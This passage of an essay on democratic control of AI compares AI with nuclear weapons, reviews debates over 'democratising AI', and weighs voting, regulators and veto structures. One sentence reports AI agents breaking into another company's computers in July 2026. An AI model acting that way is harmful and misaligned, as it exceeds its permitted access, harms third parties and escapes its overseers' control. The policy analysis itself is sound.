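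Dahl's least convincing argument, when applied to AI, is that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. This is a good reason to let voters choose a bad tax policy, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The argument therefore supports public control of AI mainly while AI's failures are small enough to survive, although guardians couldn't learn from a fatal mistake either.

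### Speed and secrecy

Delegation is easiest to defend when there is no time to ask anyone. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* examines how far this applies to nuclear weapons. A president has only minutes to retaliate before incoming missiles land, but that doesn't justify letting him start a nuclear war alone. Governments built a system for the fastest decision and then used it for slower ones too. In 1985, for example, the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe.

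AI involves both fast and slow decisions. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a legislature or regulator has time to decide beforehand whether a company may begin. When AI agents are breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, someone on duty has to be able to stop them at once. That emergency power doesn't justify letting the same official approve the next model alone.

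Secrecy is a similar case. It would be reckless to publish exactly how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the public can know that a model failed a safety test, and what the government did about it, without those details. Van Buuren thinks that far-reaching nuclear secrecy likewise results from choices about strategy and could be reduced. But she thinks the destructiveness and speed of nuclear war prevent adequate democratic control under any strategy.

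### What would it mean to democratise AI?

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use "democratising AI" to mean four things: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. These goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may call this democratic, but if most people wanted access restricted, the company has ignored them. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, was not elected to decide whether to publish his company's image generator, but he defended publishing it by warning against control by a centralised, unelected entity.

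Seger and colleagues conclude that public influence over decisions about AI should take priority over wider access to it, because wider access is desirable only if the people affected want it. For example, an AI tool for discovering medicines can also find new poisons, so the public might prefer that only a few licensed laboratories use it and that the resulting medicines be available to everyone.

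Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He gives five objections:

- AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that broad participation would answer.
- Participation duplicates institutions that already exist.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
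- It is the wrong response to the injustices that people hope it will cure.

The time that public participation takes is a serious worry. A parent with a job would find it much harder than a paid lobbyist to attend a hearing every month. But this objection applies mainly to open meetings. Seger and colleagues also recognise that people who volunteer for consultations have only a weak claim to speak for everyone, and they prefer panels chosen by lottery, to which companies could hand over some decisions. A panel of 40 paid members takes very little of the public's time.

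The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic, and says the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to. Seger and colleagues include existing legislatures and regulators among the ways to democratise it. The papers disagree mainly about whether new forms of participation are worth adding. They may also differ over legitimacy. Seger and colleagues define it as people's acceptance that a process was fair and well considered, whereas Himmelreich's first objection seems to concern the grounds that justify a decision. A panel could win wide acceptance without adding to those grounds.

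Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) disagree with Himmelreich in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* and reply to eight sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions. Neither side's case depends on the public currently being cautious. If the public became less cautious, Seger and colleagues would have to accept a public decision to release the poison-finding tool or explain what limits the public's authority.

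### When voters endanger other people

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to build superintelligence would leave about 96 per cent of the people at risk without a say. Van Buuren makes the same objection to nuclear weapons and concludes that no single state can govern them democratically, however well it treats its own citizens.

A world vote would be fairer, but not necessarily more cautious. China and India together have about a third of the world's people, and in surveys, people in much of Asia express more enthusiasm for AI than people in North America do. The world might therefore vote to accept a risk that most Americans would refuse. Many governments also don't let their citizens vote freely, so representatives from those governments would have a weak claim to speak for their citizens.

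Future generations can't vote in any country. Wales has had a commissioner to speak for them since 2016, but the commissioner can only advise and review, and ministers may reject the advice. Speaking for future people is also difficult because they have interests on both sides. Delay might deprive them of cures and wealth, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a harm to anyone. If it isn't, the case against extinction rests mostly on the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today. If humanity having no future is bad for other reasons, a vote among the living leaves out most of what is at stake.

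Living voters also differ in how long they can expect to live. A man of 75 with cancer might sensibly accept a much higher risk than his granddaughter would in return for faster medical progress. In a country with many old voters, a majority could choose that risk for her.

Some people support public control mainly because polls now favour caution, and a majority that wanted to go ahead would be a hard case for them. Suppose that 55 per cent vote for a system with a one-in-100 chance of killing everyone. The argument from consent then supports the other 45 per cent, who did not agree to the risk. Democracies already protect minorities from some majority decisions, usually through constitutional rights and courts, and a country could require a two-thirds vote before anyone built such a system. But a minority could then block a system that was safe, and people would die of diseases it might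 have cured. One defence of the higher threshold is that a country that refuses this year can approve next year, whereas it can't reverse an extinction. That argument is much weaker if a foreign rival is about to build the same system.

### Who could say no?

How easily an AI system can be stopped depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Each extra stage of decision-making makes the system easier to stop if the company needs approval first, but harder to stop if the company may go ahead until someone forbids it. The table compares examples of a legislature (the US Congress), a regulator (a five-member commission) and an international body (the United Nations Security Council).

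| Who decides | A company needs approval first | A company may go ahead unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The House, the Senate or the president can refuse approval | The House, the Senate or the president can block a ban |
| Five-member regulator | Three members can refuse approval | Three members must agree to a ban |
| UN Security Council | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France can refuse approval | Any one of those five can block a ban |

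(Congress can override the president with two-thirds of both houses.)

American AI companies can mostly build new systems unless a law forbids it. If a bill had a 14 per cent chance of getting through Congress, an attempt to ban a system would fail 86 per cent of the time, and companies could still build it. If the law instead required Congress to approve each new system, the same odds would leave the system unbuilt 86 per cent of the time. Whether the law allows or forbids new systems by default could therefore matter more than which institution decides.

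An American voter can vote against her representative in Congress, but a Kenyan can't, and neither can remove a regulator. Regulators' independence from voters is useful if voters are impatient for a new product, but it is also fragile. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has five members with fixed terms, yet President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. Kenya's government might at least have a vote on an international body. The Security Council would be a poor model, because the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, could each use their veto to protect their own companies.

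Dahl's distinction suggests that elected politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator should decide whether a system exceeds it. Suppose Congress set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Specialists' estimates for advanced AI range from almost nothing to more than one in ten, so the regulator's decision would depend mainly on which specialists it believed. Whoever appointed the regulator would in effect be choosing the level of risk, and would need to answer to the public for it.

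A country could also require approval from two bodies. Suppose each would approve a dangerous system 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve a dangerous system only 9 per cent of the time and a safe one 64 per cent of the time. But if both relied on the same safety report from the company, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of both approving a dangerous system would stay close to 30 per cent.
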